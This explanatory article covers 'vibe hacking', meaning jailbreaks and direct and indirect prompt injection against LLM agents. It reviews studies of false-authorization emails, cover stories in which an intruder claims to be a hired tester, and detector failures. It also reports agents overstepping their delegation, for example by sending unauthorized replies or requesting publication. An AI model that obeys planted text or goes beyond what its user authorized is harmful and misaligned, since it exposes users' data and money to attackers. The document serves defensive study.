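# Vibe hacking: how attackers deceive language models and AI agents to get into organizations

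## What vibe hacking means, and what an AI agent is

Vibe hacking is a loose term for attacks in which someone gets an AI model to do harm by directing it in plain language and deceiving it about its situation. The model is a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text, like those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude. An intruder may get the model's help with a break-in by claiming to be a hired security tester. Or an attacker may hide instructions in an email, and the recipient's AI assistant follows them when it reads the email. The term dates from 2025, and people already use it for several different things.

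### From vibe coding to vibe hacking

The phrase "vibe hacking" is a twist on "vibe coding", which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy coined in a post on X on February 2, 2025. In the post, which O'Toole (2025) copied to a linguistics mailing list in *Word*, Karpathy describes speaking requests aloud to a coding tool and hardly touching the keyboard. He calls this a new kind of coding, in which "you fully give in to the vibes" and "forget that the code even exists". *Vibe Coding* (2026), an entry on software engineer Martin Fowler's website, keeps to this strict sense: a person tells the model what to build, tries the result and asks for changes, but never looks at the code. Most people have dropped the last condition. Jha et al. (2026) note in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that the term now covers almost any software development through conversation with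 an AI, and that Collins Dictionary made it Word of the Year for 2025.

The phrase "vibe hacking" appeared within months of "vibe coding". In June 2025, LeadDev's *"Vibe hacking" signals seismic shift for engineering leaders* (2025) reported that Matthew Gault of WIRED was using it for a wave of AI-assisted attacks, in which both novices and experts get malicious software, phishing kits and ransomware scripts from a model with little effort. In this sense, the model writes the tools and a person uses them. *On the Surprising Efficacy of LLMs for Penetration-Testing* (2025), a paper from that July, uses the phrase in a harmless sense, for the way penetration testers, whom organizations pay to attack their systems and report the weak points, hand tedious tasks to a model in conversation. The paper counts it as a safety advantage that a human stays in charge.

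In August 2025, Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, applied the phrase to a more serious threat. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) credits the term to security researchers and uses it for coding agents that themselves carry out operations on victims' networks. About two months earlier, the phrase had referred to models that write an attacker's tools. The report used the term for an extortion campaign whose operator had given Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a cover story about authorized security testing. Newspapers picked up the term immediately. The Star's *'Vibe hacking' puts chatbots to work for cybercriminals* (2025) presented it as the dark counterpart of vibe coding and stressed that criminals were tricking the chatbots.

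The criminologists Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, define vibe hacking as fairly skilled criminals using vibe coding and similar methods to speed up their work. They call the term misleading because most of what the model does in such cases is basic programming and not hacking in any sense. Their criticism is fair for the sense LeadDev took from WIRED, but it fits Anthropic's case less well, since there Claude Code scanned networks and extracted login credentials during the intrusions.

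Other writers have stretched the term further. The AI school aivancity uses it to mean steering a chatbot by tone. A user who adopts a chummy or conspiratorial manner may get answers that a blunt question would not. aivancity's *Vibe hacking* attributes this sense to Anthropic, but the vibe-hacking chapter of Anthropic's August report is about intrusion and extortion, not tone. LeadDev's article also uses the term for attacks on people, in which attackers use AI to imitate the tone and timing of a team's messages so that a fake request looks like ordinary office traffic. The electronics company Sharp, in a marketing blog, uses it for both convincing fake messages and hidden manipulation of AI systems. The term has no settled definition, so a reader who sees it in a headline has to work out from the story which of these things happened.

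From here on, vibe hacking means deceiving a language model, or an agent built on one, through the text it receives. This includes the cover story in Anthropic's case and the instructions hidden in an email. It excludes malicious code that a model wrote without being deceived, and fake messages that fool only people. A model is deceived when someone gives it false text, or orders they have no right to give, and it responds in a way that would be appropriate if the text were true or the orders legitimate. This definition doesn't depend on whether models have beliefs.

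### Two situations

Such deception happens in two different situations. In one, the attacker operates the model. He types requests from an account and uses the model against an organization that may never have used AI. The extortion campaign worked this way. The model's provider can see the traffic, at least in principle, and can close the account, as Anthropic did.

In the other, the model works for the victim. A firm has given an AI assistant access to its mail or files, and the attacker gets the assistant to read text he wrote, without logging in to it. He does not need to steal a password if the assistant already has the access he wants. The traffic also doesn't look like a criminal's, because the account belongs to an honest customer making legitimate requests.

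The second situation is hard to understand without knowing roughly how this kind of assistant works. The first is much more dangerous with an agent than with a chatbot that can only produce text.

### How an agent works

A language model takes a stretch of text and computes which tokens are likely to come next. A token is a word or a fragment of a word, and the software represents each one as a whole number that identifies it in a fixed vocabulary. The software builds an answer one token at a time by picking a token, adding it to the text and running the model again.

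A model's context is all the text it has available at a given moment: instructions, conversation, documents and results from other programs. Apart from that, it has only what it learned in training. It has no separate way to check who is typing or whether a contract someone mentions exists.

The user writes only a part of this text. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent Codex assembles the context as a list of items, each with a role that indicates how much weight it should carry. The roles, from highest to lowest priority, are system, developer, user and assistant. Before the user's first request come items that the user did not type, including standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, rules about permissions, and a note of which folder the agent is working in. The standing instructions that an application's developer places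 at the start are called the system prompt. A shop's chatbot, for example, might have a system prompt that tells it to be polite, to discuss only the shop's products and to keep certain business information private. A model may not reliably give each role its intended weight, and much of the security problem stems from this.

On its own, the model can only produce text. To do anything else it needs tools, which are ordinary programs for searching the web, opening a file or sending an email. To use one, the model produces a tool call, a piece of text in an agreed format that specifies the tool and what to do with it. The software around the model recognizes the format, runs the tool and adds the result to the context. Then it runs the model again on the longer text. The cycle repeats until the model produces an ordinary message to the user instead of another tool call.

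A model in such a cycle is an agent, though people have argued a great deal over that word. The programmer Simon Willison once collected 211 definitions of it from Twitter users. In *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025), he settled on a program that "runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal". He didn't require that a person set the goal, because one model can now set goals for another. Business people often use the word to mean a replacement for an employee, but Willison's definition is enough to explain the attacks.

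One example of an AI agent is an assistant that summarizes a mailbox. Its developer has instructed it, in a system prompt, to be brief and to ask before sending anything. It has three tools, one each for listing, opening and sending messages. The user asks it to summarize the unread mail.

1. The software assembles the context from the system prompt, the descriptions of the three tools and the user's request. The model's output is a tool call to list the unread messages.
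2. The software runs the tool and adds the result. There are three messages: one from a colleague, one from a supplier and a newsletter. The model, run again on the longer context, calls for the first message.
3. The software adds the full text of the colleague's email. In the same way the model calls for the supplier's email and then the newsletter, and the software adds each in turn.
4. The model's next output contains no tool call. It is a summary: the meeting has moved to Thursday, the invoice is due at the end of the month, the newsletter can wait. The loop stops and the user reads the answer.

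The model has run five times for one request. By the last run, its context contains text from the developer, the user and three correspondents, though the user never asked the correspondents to direct the assistant. The assistant also had access to a tool for sending mail throughout, though the task didn't require it.

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, write one turn of this loop as a formula:

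aₜ ~ f( · | p, Trₜ₋₁, Mₜ)

The action a at step t is drawn from the model f, given the user's prompt p, the trajectory Tr and the memory M. The sign ~ means "drawn from", since the choice is partly random. The trajectory is every earlier action and its result. The memory holds the system prompt and any notes the agent has kept from earlier sessions. The supplier's email is part of Tr. An outsider who cannot change the model, the system prompt or the user's request can still add to the trajectory by sending an email, and every later action depends on that trajectory.

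A mailbox summary takes a handful of steps, but larger jobs take many more. Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls between one user message and the next. A model can handle only so many tokens in one run, a limit known as its context window. When a conversation gets close to that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version and continues.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

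Security researchers have names for the main ways of abusing this arrangement, and the names differ chiefly in who supplies the deceptive text.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model do something its safety training should make it refuse. Siu and colleagues give the example of a researcher who asks a biology agent for instructions for turning anthrax into a weapon. The researcher is properly logged in under his own account, but the agent should refuse this request from anybody. If there is any deception, only the model is deceived, since the user knows what he is doing. *Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on models that slip security flaws into code, observes that in many jailbreaks it is unclear who the victim is. A model that writes a hateful speech in a private chat has not yet harmed anyone in particular. But when an intruder talks an agent into attacking a network, the victim is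 clearly the organization that owns the network.

That last case doesn't quite fit the formal definition. Siu and colleagues reserve "jailbreak" for goals that an agent should refuse in every context, but penetration testers probe company networks for weaknesses every day with the owner's consent. The intruder's probing is a crime because the owner hasn't consented, and the intruder lies to the agent about that consent. People still commonly call this a jailbreak.

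Prompt injection is text from an attacker that makes a model depart from what its developer or its user wants. The name dates from 2022. In direct prompt injection, the person using the model types text that conflicts with the developer's instructions. For example, a company might instruct its customer-service agent never to reveal how it sets prices, and a customer might tell the agent to disregard that instruction and explain. The question isn't dangerous in itself, and Siu and colleagues point out that an internal auditor might properly ask it. The customer deceives the model about whose instructions take priority, and the company bears the loss. An agent that resists every jailbreak may still answer, because its safety training doesn't teach it to withhold pricing formulas. Direct injection also falls under both of the two situations, because the attacker is operating a model that belongs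 to his victim.

Indirect prompt injection needs no access to the system. The attacker plants text in material that the model will read while working for someone else. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a recruiter whose AI system scores job applications. One applicant's CV contains text that the recruiter cannot see, telling the system to approve him for interview. The same thing would happen in the mailbox example if the supplier's email told the assistant to forward other messages and the assistant did so. Here, both the model and the user are deceived. The model treats a stranger's sentence as an instruction from its user, and the user believes he is only getting a summary. The harm falls on the user, his employer, and anyone whose data was in the mailbox.

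Sources classify jailbreaks and prompt injections differently. *Agent Security Needs Redefinition through a Holistic Framework* (2026) separates jailbreaks and direct injection from indirect injection by whether the command came from an authenticated (logged-in) user. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) uses the attacker's aim instead, so that a jailbreaker wants forbidden content, while an injector exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text. British government guidance, *AI Insights*, says that jailbreaking is about access to the model's internal workings, which matches neither paper and would mislead a reader who took it literally. For an organization, the most useful distinction is who gave the command, because it shows whether to look for the attacker among the users or among the strangers whose text the agent reads.

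Even so, a command from a stranger is not always an attack. A user who tells an agent to follow a recipe from a website wants it to use the oven temperature given there. Siu and colleagues therefore count an instruction as indirect prompt injection only if it came from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. Using the recipe's oven temperature serves the task, so that instruction is not an injection, but one on the same page to send the user's mail to a stranger would be.

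In a harder case, Siu and colleagues imagine a recipe page that tells a shopping agent which of the user's payment methods to use for the ingredients. Paying serves the task, so the instruction doesn't meet both conditions for an injection, and the paper's general formula for a secure action would also allow the payment. Siu and colleagues still call it a security violation, because only the user may choose how to pay. Their verdict seems right and the formula too permissive, since an action can help with the task and still fall outside the delegation, meaning what the user has authorized the agent to do.

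## Why a model can mistake an attacker's text for an instruction

Whether an instruction in an email is a prompt injection depends partly on who wrote it. The software around an agent usually has some information about the author, because it fetched the email and took the user's request from somewhere else. The model receives that information only as more text.

### One sequence of tokens

In the mailbox example, the software keeps the context as a list of items. A model can take in only one sequence of tokens, so the software has to join the items together. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers who work with open models, explains how. A template writes out the messages one after another and adds control tokens that mark where a message begins or ends and whether it belongs to the system, the user or the assistant.

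Commercial products do much the same. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, when a developer gives Claude tools, the interface builds one system prompt from the tool definitions, the tool settings and the developer's own system prompt. Coding agents add more text, including instruction files stored with the project, source files that a search picked out as relevant, notes from earlier sessions, and error messages from test runs (Jha et al.).

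If the context has n tokens, x₁ to xₙ, the probability of an answer with m tokens, y₁ to yₘ, is

P(y₁, …, yₘ | x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ᵢ P(yᵢ | x₁, …, xₙ, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

The sign ∏ means that the probabilities for i = 1 to m are multiplied together. Each is the probability of one token, given the whole context and the answer so far. The answer can also be a tool call. The formula has no term for who wrote a token, so the supplier's email and the system prompt enter it in the same way, as x's. Any of these tokens can raise or lower the probability of a tool call that sends mail.

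The role markers are also among the x's, and they work only because the model has seen them in training. Hugging Face's guide shows two chat models made from the same base model. One uses an opening and a closing marker around each user message, while the other labels each message with the speaker's role. Either model would perform far worse with the wrong markers. If the marker that opens the assistant's turn is missing, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it.

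*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes how the markers came about. An early model given an arithmetic question might continue with another arithmetic question, so people typed speaker labels, as in a play script, to get answers. Developers later replaced these labels with formal markers that the software inserts and users don't control, and came to rely on them for security. But a marker only influences the probabilities of what the model writes next. Nothing in the architecture prevents text marked as a tool result from having the effect of a command.

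### What the attacker controls

The formula for one turn of an agent's loop put everything the agent had read and done into a single trajectory. To describe attacks, it helps to separate the text by source. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentVisor*, do this in a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker wants and what he can change. In slightly simpler symbols, it is

Tₜ = A(S, U, Hₜ₋₁, Cₜ)

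- Tₜ is the tool call at step t, or nothing if the agent doesn't call a tool.
- A is the agent.
- S is the system instruction and U is the user's request.
- Hₜ₋₁ is the history of earlier tool calls and their results.
- Cₜ is outside material that the agent has retrieved, such as a web page or an email.

The attacker wants a tool call that nobody authorized. He cannot change the agent, the system instruction or the tools' code, but he controls part of one argument. Let δ be the text he writes and ⊕ the operation of adding it to something harmless. In direct prompt injection he is the user, and there is no outside material:

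T = A(S, U ⊕ δ, ∅)

The customer who asks an agent for its company's pricing rules is doing this. In indirect prompt injection the user's request is honest, and the attacker's text arrives with the retrieved material:

Tₜ = A(S, U, Hₜ₋₁, Cₜ ⊕ δ)

Here U is the request for a summary and Cₜ ⊕ δ is the supplier's email with the attacker's text, δ, planted in it. At the next step that email is part of the history, so δ can affect later tool calls without further action by the attacker.

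The notation gives A four separate arguments, but in a real system the software joins them into one sequence before the model runs, and the operation ⊕ leaves no boundary that the model could check. The assumption that an attacker can't influence S also fails if an outsider wrote part of it. For example, Anthropic's interface puts tool definitions in the system prompt, and those may come from another company.

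### The discovery of the indirect form

Early work on prompt injection assumed that the attacker typed the text himself. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the indirect form in *Not what you've signed up for*, as companies rushed to connect chatbots to search engines and email. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, on code-completion tools and on test applications they built on GPT-4. Microsoft's Edge browser let Bing Chat read whatever page the user had open, and the researchers found that instructions on the page influenced the chatbot even when the user couldn't see them.

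They explained that retrieval blurs the line between data and instructions, so processing a stranger's text becomes much like running a stranger's program. They went through the standard categories of computer crime and found a counterpart for each, from data theft and fraud to malware and loss of service. They also anticipated that email assistants could pass planted text from one user to the next, and that planted text could persist in an agent's memory. Their worked demonstrations proved that the attack was possible, but they gave no success rates.

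### Why the fix for SQL injection does not carry over

Databases have had a similar problem since the 1990s. Programs send them commands in a language called SQL, and a carelessly written website might build a command by pasting in whatever a visitor typed into a form. If the visitor typed a fragment of SQL instead of a name, the database would run it. Parameterised queries fix this. The program sends the command with a placeholder and supplies the visitor's text separately, as a value, so the database cannot interpret that text as a command, whatever it contains.

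David C of the National Cyber Security Centre considers the comparison with SQL injection dangerous, because it suggests that prompt injection has a similar fix. A database treats commands and data differently, while a language model only predicts the next token. He concludes that prompt injection may never be totally mitigated, and calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special privileges that is tricked into misusing them for someone who lacks them.

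A model that summarizes an email has to let the email shape its output, and the same computation that produces the summary also chooses the tool calls. The email can therefore influence which tools the model calls, whereas a database can store a customer's name without the name affecting which command it carries out.

The closest equivalent to a placeholder is an experimental change to the model itself. An ordinary model first converts each token into a fixed list of numbers called an embedding. The word "delete" has the same embedding in the user's request as in a stranger's email, so the model must infer from the surrounding text whether to act on it. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) gave data tokens a different embedding by rotating the original one, using labels from software that tracks which text is data. The paper compared small open models with this change to ordinary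 ones that had only markers and a written explanation. The average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one set of indirect injections and from 45.6% to 28.1% on a harder set, although neither kind of model had been trained to resist attacks. The missing label evidently matters, but David C's conclusion still holds because some attacks succeeded even with the label, whereas a parameterised query lets none through.

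### Which instruction wins

Developers train models to rank instructions by source, with the system prompt above the user and the user above tool results. *IH-Benchmark* (McCauley, Kan and Martin, 2026) tested 32 model configurations on 2,323 conflicts between sources. On average, models upheld the system prompt against the user in 84.6% of cases, but upheld the user's request against a tool result in only 69.6%. When there was no conflict, they succeeded about 97% of the time. Results varied widely between models. Against instructions in tool results, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% and Qwen 3 235B scored 5.4%. Most of the conflicting instructions were harmless, such as answering in another language, and no attacker was adapting them to the model, so even a perfect score doesn't show that a model is immune to attack.

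The way an instruction is presented also affects how often models resist it. When a tool result simply contained the conflicting instruction, models resisted it 75.4% of the time. That fell to 64.0% when the instruction looked separate from the surrounding text and asked the model to set its task aside, though Grok 4.20's rate rose from 50.6% to 77.2%. Models also resisted slightly more often when the honest user described the result he wanted than when he named the tool to use.

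Unlike an email, a system prompt comes first, has its own marker and reads like a policy. In *Position, Role or Label?*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) varied these features separately, using almost 1.9 million replies from 14 open-weight models. In one test, five sources each contained an instruction to use a different naming style for the same piece of data, and one Qwen model followed the instruction in the tool result.

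When two conflicting lines were in the same message, the models followed the first one in 72% to 95% of the replies that followed either, depending on the model. When the lines were in separate messages, the models followed the earlier one in only 23% to 63% of such replies. When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line, every Qwen model followed the later line in most cases. OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, which OpenAI had trained to rank sources, followed the policy in most cases.

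In tasks that involved calling a tool or writing a file, every model followed the same policy less often when it was in the real system message than when it was labelled text in an ordinary user message. The difference ranged from 6 to 49 percentage points. The cause may be the tool definitions, which these models' templates put next to the system prompt, rather than the system role itself, because the drop disappeared in formatting tasks, which had no tools. The instructions were mostly single lines, and commercial models may behave differently. Still, a developer can't assume that a model will follow a rule because it is in the system prompt. The user may not find out that the model ignored it, since at most 3% of replies mentioned a conflict or hedged.

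Other tests support this. Of the eight models tested in *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026), some favoured the system message, some favoured the user, and for the rest the channel made no difference. Conflicts between instructions are even harder to resolve when there are more levels of priority. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), the best of 13 models resolved only 42.7% of conflicts correctly. GPT-5.4 resolved 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for GPT-5 on tests with two levels.

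To look for the cause inside the models, Ye and colleagues put the same web text inside each role's markers and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the text was identical, the probe could learn only the effect of the markers. They then took messages from 200 real conversations and marked them as tool results. The probe still gave them a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model. The models' internal activity therefore represented text that sounded like a user's as user text, even when it was marked as a tool result.

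This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Ye and colleagues ran 1,000 trials in which a web page contained a command telling an agent to send out a private file. They kept the command constant and varied the text around it. The attack succeeded in 2% of attempts when the command registered least strongly with the model as user text, and in 70% when it registered most strongly. In the same probes, tokens further from the start registered less strongly as system text, which may explain why rules late in a long system prompt carry less weight.

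Ye and colleagues conclude that models obey planted text because they misjudge its source, but that may not be the whole explanation. Ying and colleagues found that agents built on GPT-4o and GLM-4.7 could often identify an injection when asked directly, and they observe that agents may still act on one during a task. Ye and colleagues would attribute this ability to memory of familiar attacks, which doesn't help against new ones. The two findings are compatible, but Ying and colleagues' result means that a model's ability to spot an injection is weak evidence that it will resist one.

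### False instructions and false premises

The attacker's text can also be a false statement instead of an order. *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. Refund requests are routine, and the agent should process this one if the approval is real. If the approval is invented, the agent is still following its proper instructions when it processes the refund, but it is relying on a false premise. An intruder can deceive a model in the same way by claiming that the target has hired him for a security test.

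Even if a model could perfectly separate instructions from data, an attacker could still deceive it with false information. A parameterised query stops a database from running a visitor's text as a command, but the database will still store a false address. An agent that ignored every claim in its emails wouldn't be fooled by invented approvals, but it would also be useless for processing refunds.

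Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested filters on 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in one clause. The sender claimed in one version that company policy had already authorized the assistant to reply, and wrote in the other only that an automatic reply would be fine. Two filters designed to detect prompt injection scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test was difficult because the filters received only the email and not what the user had authorized, but many real filters have the same limitation.

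They also gave the emails to an assistant running on the open model Llama 3.3 70B, whose user had asked only for a summary. It sent a reply in 54.0% of cases with the false authorization and 49.8% without it. The false authorization therefore added about four percentage points, and most of the failures came from the model's poor tracking of what its user had delegated to it.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian also argue, informally, that no fixed policy can block every such attack without also blocking some legitimate requests. They draw on contextual integrity, a theory that judges a flow of information by the norms of its setting. If an action would be proper under some circumstances, an attacker can claim that those circumstances hold. An agent with no independent evidence can't tell his claim from a true one, so a rule that blocks him also blocks people who make the same claim truthfully. The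 argument applies only when the agent lacks such evidence. If its software can look up the department head's approval in a record that outsiders can't alter, the agent doesn't have to rely on the email's claim.

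## How false context makes a harmful request look legitimate

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian consider the invented refund approval typical of the attacks that future agents will face. They argue that many prompt injections work without a suspicious command, through a false statement that would justify the requested action if it were true. A filter that searches emails for commands will miss such a statement.

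*The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion, using the example of a document that asks its reader to send a completed report to an address. The agent should treat that request as part of the content if the user wanted a summary, but as a valid instruction if the user wanted it to do whatever the document asks. An earlier survey, *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026), also found that the usual definition of prompt injection, data that takes effect as a command, is not enough for tasks in which the agent must read something to find out what to do.

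According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), the most effective real attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or tricking people. Detecting such an attack is therefore as hard as detecting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it. OpenAI reproduces a 2025 email that looked like a routine follow-up on personnel matters and claimed that the recipient's AI assistant was fully authorized to process employee data. The attack worked in half of the tests that used one user request. But the email also contained instructions for what to do with the data, so it only partly supports the claim that attackers can succeed without giving commands.

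### The five parameters of contextual integrity

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian explain such attacks using contextual integrity, a theory of privacy that the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum introduced in 2004. Under this theory, a patient may tell a doctor about an illness, but the doctor may not pass the same facts to the patient's employer, because the two settings have different norms.

Researchers first applied the theory of contextual integrity to what language models disclose. Schneier on Security's *LLMs and Contextual Integrity* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that tested models that remember personal details from earlier sessions. Leading models revealed up to 69% of the details inappropriately. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to an agent's actions. They treat an action as a flow from whoever requested it, through the agent, to whoever it affects, and judge that flow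 by the theory's five parameters.

Suppose that an employee in a finance office has told her agent to process approved travel refunds, and the email with the department head's supposed approval arrives. The parameters then look like this:

| Parameter | Question about the action | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | Who originated the request? | The traveller who wrote the email |
| Receiver | Who gets the result? | The traveller, as a payment |
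| Subject | Whose data or interests are involved? | The traveller's, and those of the company that pays |
| Information type | What action or transfer does the request call for? | A travel refund |
| Transmission principle | Under what authority may it happen? | The user's instruction to process refunds that the department head has approved |

The first four rows can be identical in an honest request and a fraudulent one. The traveller may be a real employee who took a real trip and is lying only about the approval. That lie concerns the transmission principle, and the email contains a claim of approval, not the approval itself. An outsider who poses as an employee also lies about who the sender is.

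Older and cruder injections also fit this scheme. An attacker who disguises text as a system message gives a false sender, and one who tells a model to disregard its instructions claims an authority they lack. The scheme fits so many attacks partly because the transmission principle covers any condition on an action. It is therefore more useful for working out which fact an agent failed to check than for predicting which attacks will succeed.

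Even when an action's parameters are correct, the agent must still judge whether the action is legitimate. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian imagine an email that claims no authority but asks the agent to confirm a meeting because an important client has been waiting since Monday and may take his business elsewhere. Confirming the meeting serves the user if the story is true, but if it is false, the same concern for the user's interests leads the agent to do what the attacker wants.

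False statements can also do harm without making a forbidden action look permitted. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) studied coding agents that had to choose between two software packages. One publisher's description falsely stated that the rival package was no longer in development. The publisher used his own account and gave the agents no instructions. One agent chose that publisher's package in all 72 test pairs. Across 13 other agents, the attack succeeded in 50.7% of decisions, with success rates for individual models ranging from zero to almost 100%. The user had authorized the agent to pick either package, so checking only whether its action was authorized would not reveal the attack.

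### The paired emails

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian used a language model to write 4,200 pairs of business emails on subjects such as invoices, contracts and recruitment. In one pair, a contracts department sends a revised supplier agreement. In one version it claims that the assistant is authorized to acknowledge the agreement, and in the other it only invites an automated reply. Both versions mention the assistant, so a detector can't tell them apart by that word, and neither uses the stock phrases of older prompt injections.

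They tested two detectors from Meta, Prompt Guard and Prompt Guard 2, on all 8,400 emails. A detector gives each email a score, with higher scores for those that look more like attacks. The standard measure of how well the scores separate two groups is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If s₊ is the score of a randomly chosen email with the false authorization and s₋ the score of a randomly chosen email without it, then

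AUROC = P(s₊ > s₋) + ½ P(s₊ = s₋)

AUROC is the probability that the detector ranks the two emails correctly, counting ties as half. The results, 0.43 and 0.59, are close to the 0.5 that coin-flipping would give. AUROC doesn't depend on the score at which the detector raises an alarm, so a stricter setting wouldn't have helped.

These detectors evidently don't respond to claims of authority. A detector trained on such emails might well learn to recognize the claims, but it would then flag true ones too. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026) argues more broadly that current defences assume an injection arrives as an instruction, so they largely miss false statements that contain no instruction. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) adds that even a perfect detector would show only whether untrusted text is present, not whether anyone has authorized the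 requested operation.

The second part of the experiment tested what an assistant did with the emails, each of which came with one of two user requests. Under restrictive delegation, the user asked only for something like a summary, so the assistant should never have sent a reply. Under permissive delegation, the user asked for a reply, so the assistant should almost always have sent one. The models were Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama with extra training against prompt injection. The table shows the share of cases in which each model sent an email.

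| Model | Restrictive, neutral email | Restrictive, false authorization | Permissive, neutral email | Permissive, false authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 49.8% | 54.0% | 97.3% | 97.7% |
| SecAlign-70B | 85.1% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 99.8% |

Llama's sending rate rose by 44 to 48 percentage points when the user permitted replies. SecAlign's rose by only 12 to 15 points, because it was already replying to most emails without permission. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian suggest that SecAlign's training suppressed responses to the typical form of an injection without improving its judgment of what the user had delegated. They also suggest the training may have assumed a simpler setting where no outside text should lead to an action.

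The assistant's system prompt probably raised all these figures. It instructed the assistant to send emails directly when appropriate, without asking the user, and listed common communication norms among the things that make a reply appropriate. Acknowledging a contract could reasonably fall within those norms when the sender has invited an automated reply, so the figures for neutral emails depend on a strict reading of the user's request.

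The results for Llama also don't apply to every model. An assistant built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 replied without authorization to only 0.67% of a sample of these emails. But when Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian adapted the false context to that assistant, they succeeded in 96.7% of cases.

A separate test used about 4,300 injections that people wrote for a public contest, most of them easier to recognize. The assistant had to summarize the emails and flag suspicious content. Neither model sent anything, so SecAlign was no safer than Llama here, and it flagged only 54.6% of the injections, compared with Llama's 89.8%. An organization that wants to know who is targeting it needs an assistant that both ignores injections and reports them.

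Studies of automated code review differ on how easily false statements sway models. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) describes one study in which notes about earlier analyses and similar cues influenced all eight models tested. In another, misleading descriptions of code changes hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities after repeated refinement, but blunt ones sometimes raised suspicion instead. A third study found that misleading comments in the code had no significant effect on leading models. As with the emails, a false statement seems much more dangerous when the attacker has adapted it to the system.

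### When the limits of a delegation are unclear

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody is trying to deceive it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian wrote 300 scenarios in which a user delegates a type of work, such as handling a colleague's routine requests, without saying what that excludes. The colleague then asks for something outside the delegation, either as the first request or after the agent has handled one to ten legitimate ones.

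With that history, the share of cases in which the model carried out the excluded request fell from 29.9% to 7.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 32.2% to 24.2% for Gemini 3 Pro and from 36.2% to 24.5% for GPT-5.4. The models still carried out more than 90% of legitimate requests, so they hadn't simply become more reluctant to act. The earlier requests apparently served as examples of what the user had meant, though they helped Claude far more than the other two models.

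An attacker can also exploit conversation history. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian warn that someone who shapes the early exchanges could change what an agent thinks its user allows. *ContextLure* (2026) describes how harmless information from earlier conversations can make a later malicious request more effective.

*Agent-to-Agent Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (Boots, 2026) tested whether citing an earlier agreement makes an agent more likely to request an action the user hasn't approved. An agent agreed to prepare a short brief and have it checked, and another agent then proposed publishing it, which the user had not approved. The first agent requested publication in 26 of 60 cases, and in 58 of 60 when the proposal also presented the earlier agreement as a reason to publish. The agreement, the brief and the user's permissions were the same in both versions. The test shows that a true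 statement about the past can mislead an agent about what it may do now. It used only one small model, Qwen3-4B, and two fictional tasks, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger models.

An agent can also mistake authorization for one request as authorization for another in the same message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian built 100 scenarios in which a colleague forwards an email from an outside contact and asks for two things. The user has authorized the first, an internal task such as creating a ticket, but not the second, a message to the outside contact that might, for example, confirm a commitment to a supplier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent the outside message in 6% of scenarios, compared with 34% for GPT-5.4 and 65% for GPT-5.2.

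The agents in these scenarios treated permission for one item as permission for both, although no one had lied. Most of these failures stopped when the user added one clear sentence saying that outside communication needed his approval. The rate fell to zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude and to 12% for GPT-5.2. But users often delegate in vague terms and can't foresee every case that needs a limit.

### The impossibility argument

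Clearer instructions don't help an agent that knows exactly what its user wants and can't find out whether the facts are as an email claims. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's argument that no fixed policy can stop every such attack concerns this situation. It began as an informal argument, but the second version of the paper, from November 2026, adds a theorem that sets out the steps. Let w be a state of the world. In that state the agent observes

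O(w) = (z(w), u(w))

where z(w) is the information it has verified and u(w) is everything else. In the refund example, take a state w⁺, in which the department head has approved the refund and paying is proper, and a state w⁻, in which she hasn't and an attacker has written the same email. If the agent can't check, it observes the same thing in both states, so O(w⁺) = O(w⁻) = o. Let π(o) be the probability that the agent acts after observing o. Its probability of carrying out the attack in w⁻ is π(o), and its probability of blocking the proper action in w⁺ is 1 − π(o). Whatever the policy,

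π(o) + (1 − π(o)) = 1

so at least one of the two probabilities is ½ or more. An agent that pays 90% of such requests will pay a fraudster 90% of the time and refuse an honest traveller 10% of the time. Acting at random only moves errors from one kind to the other.

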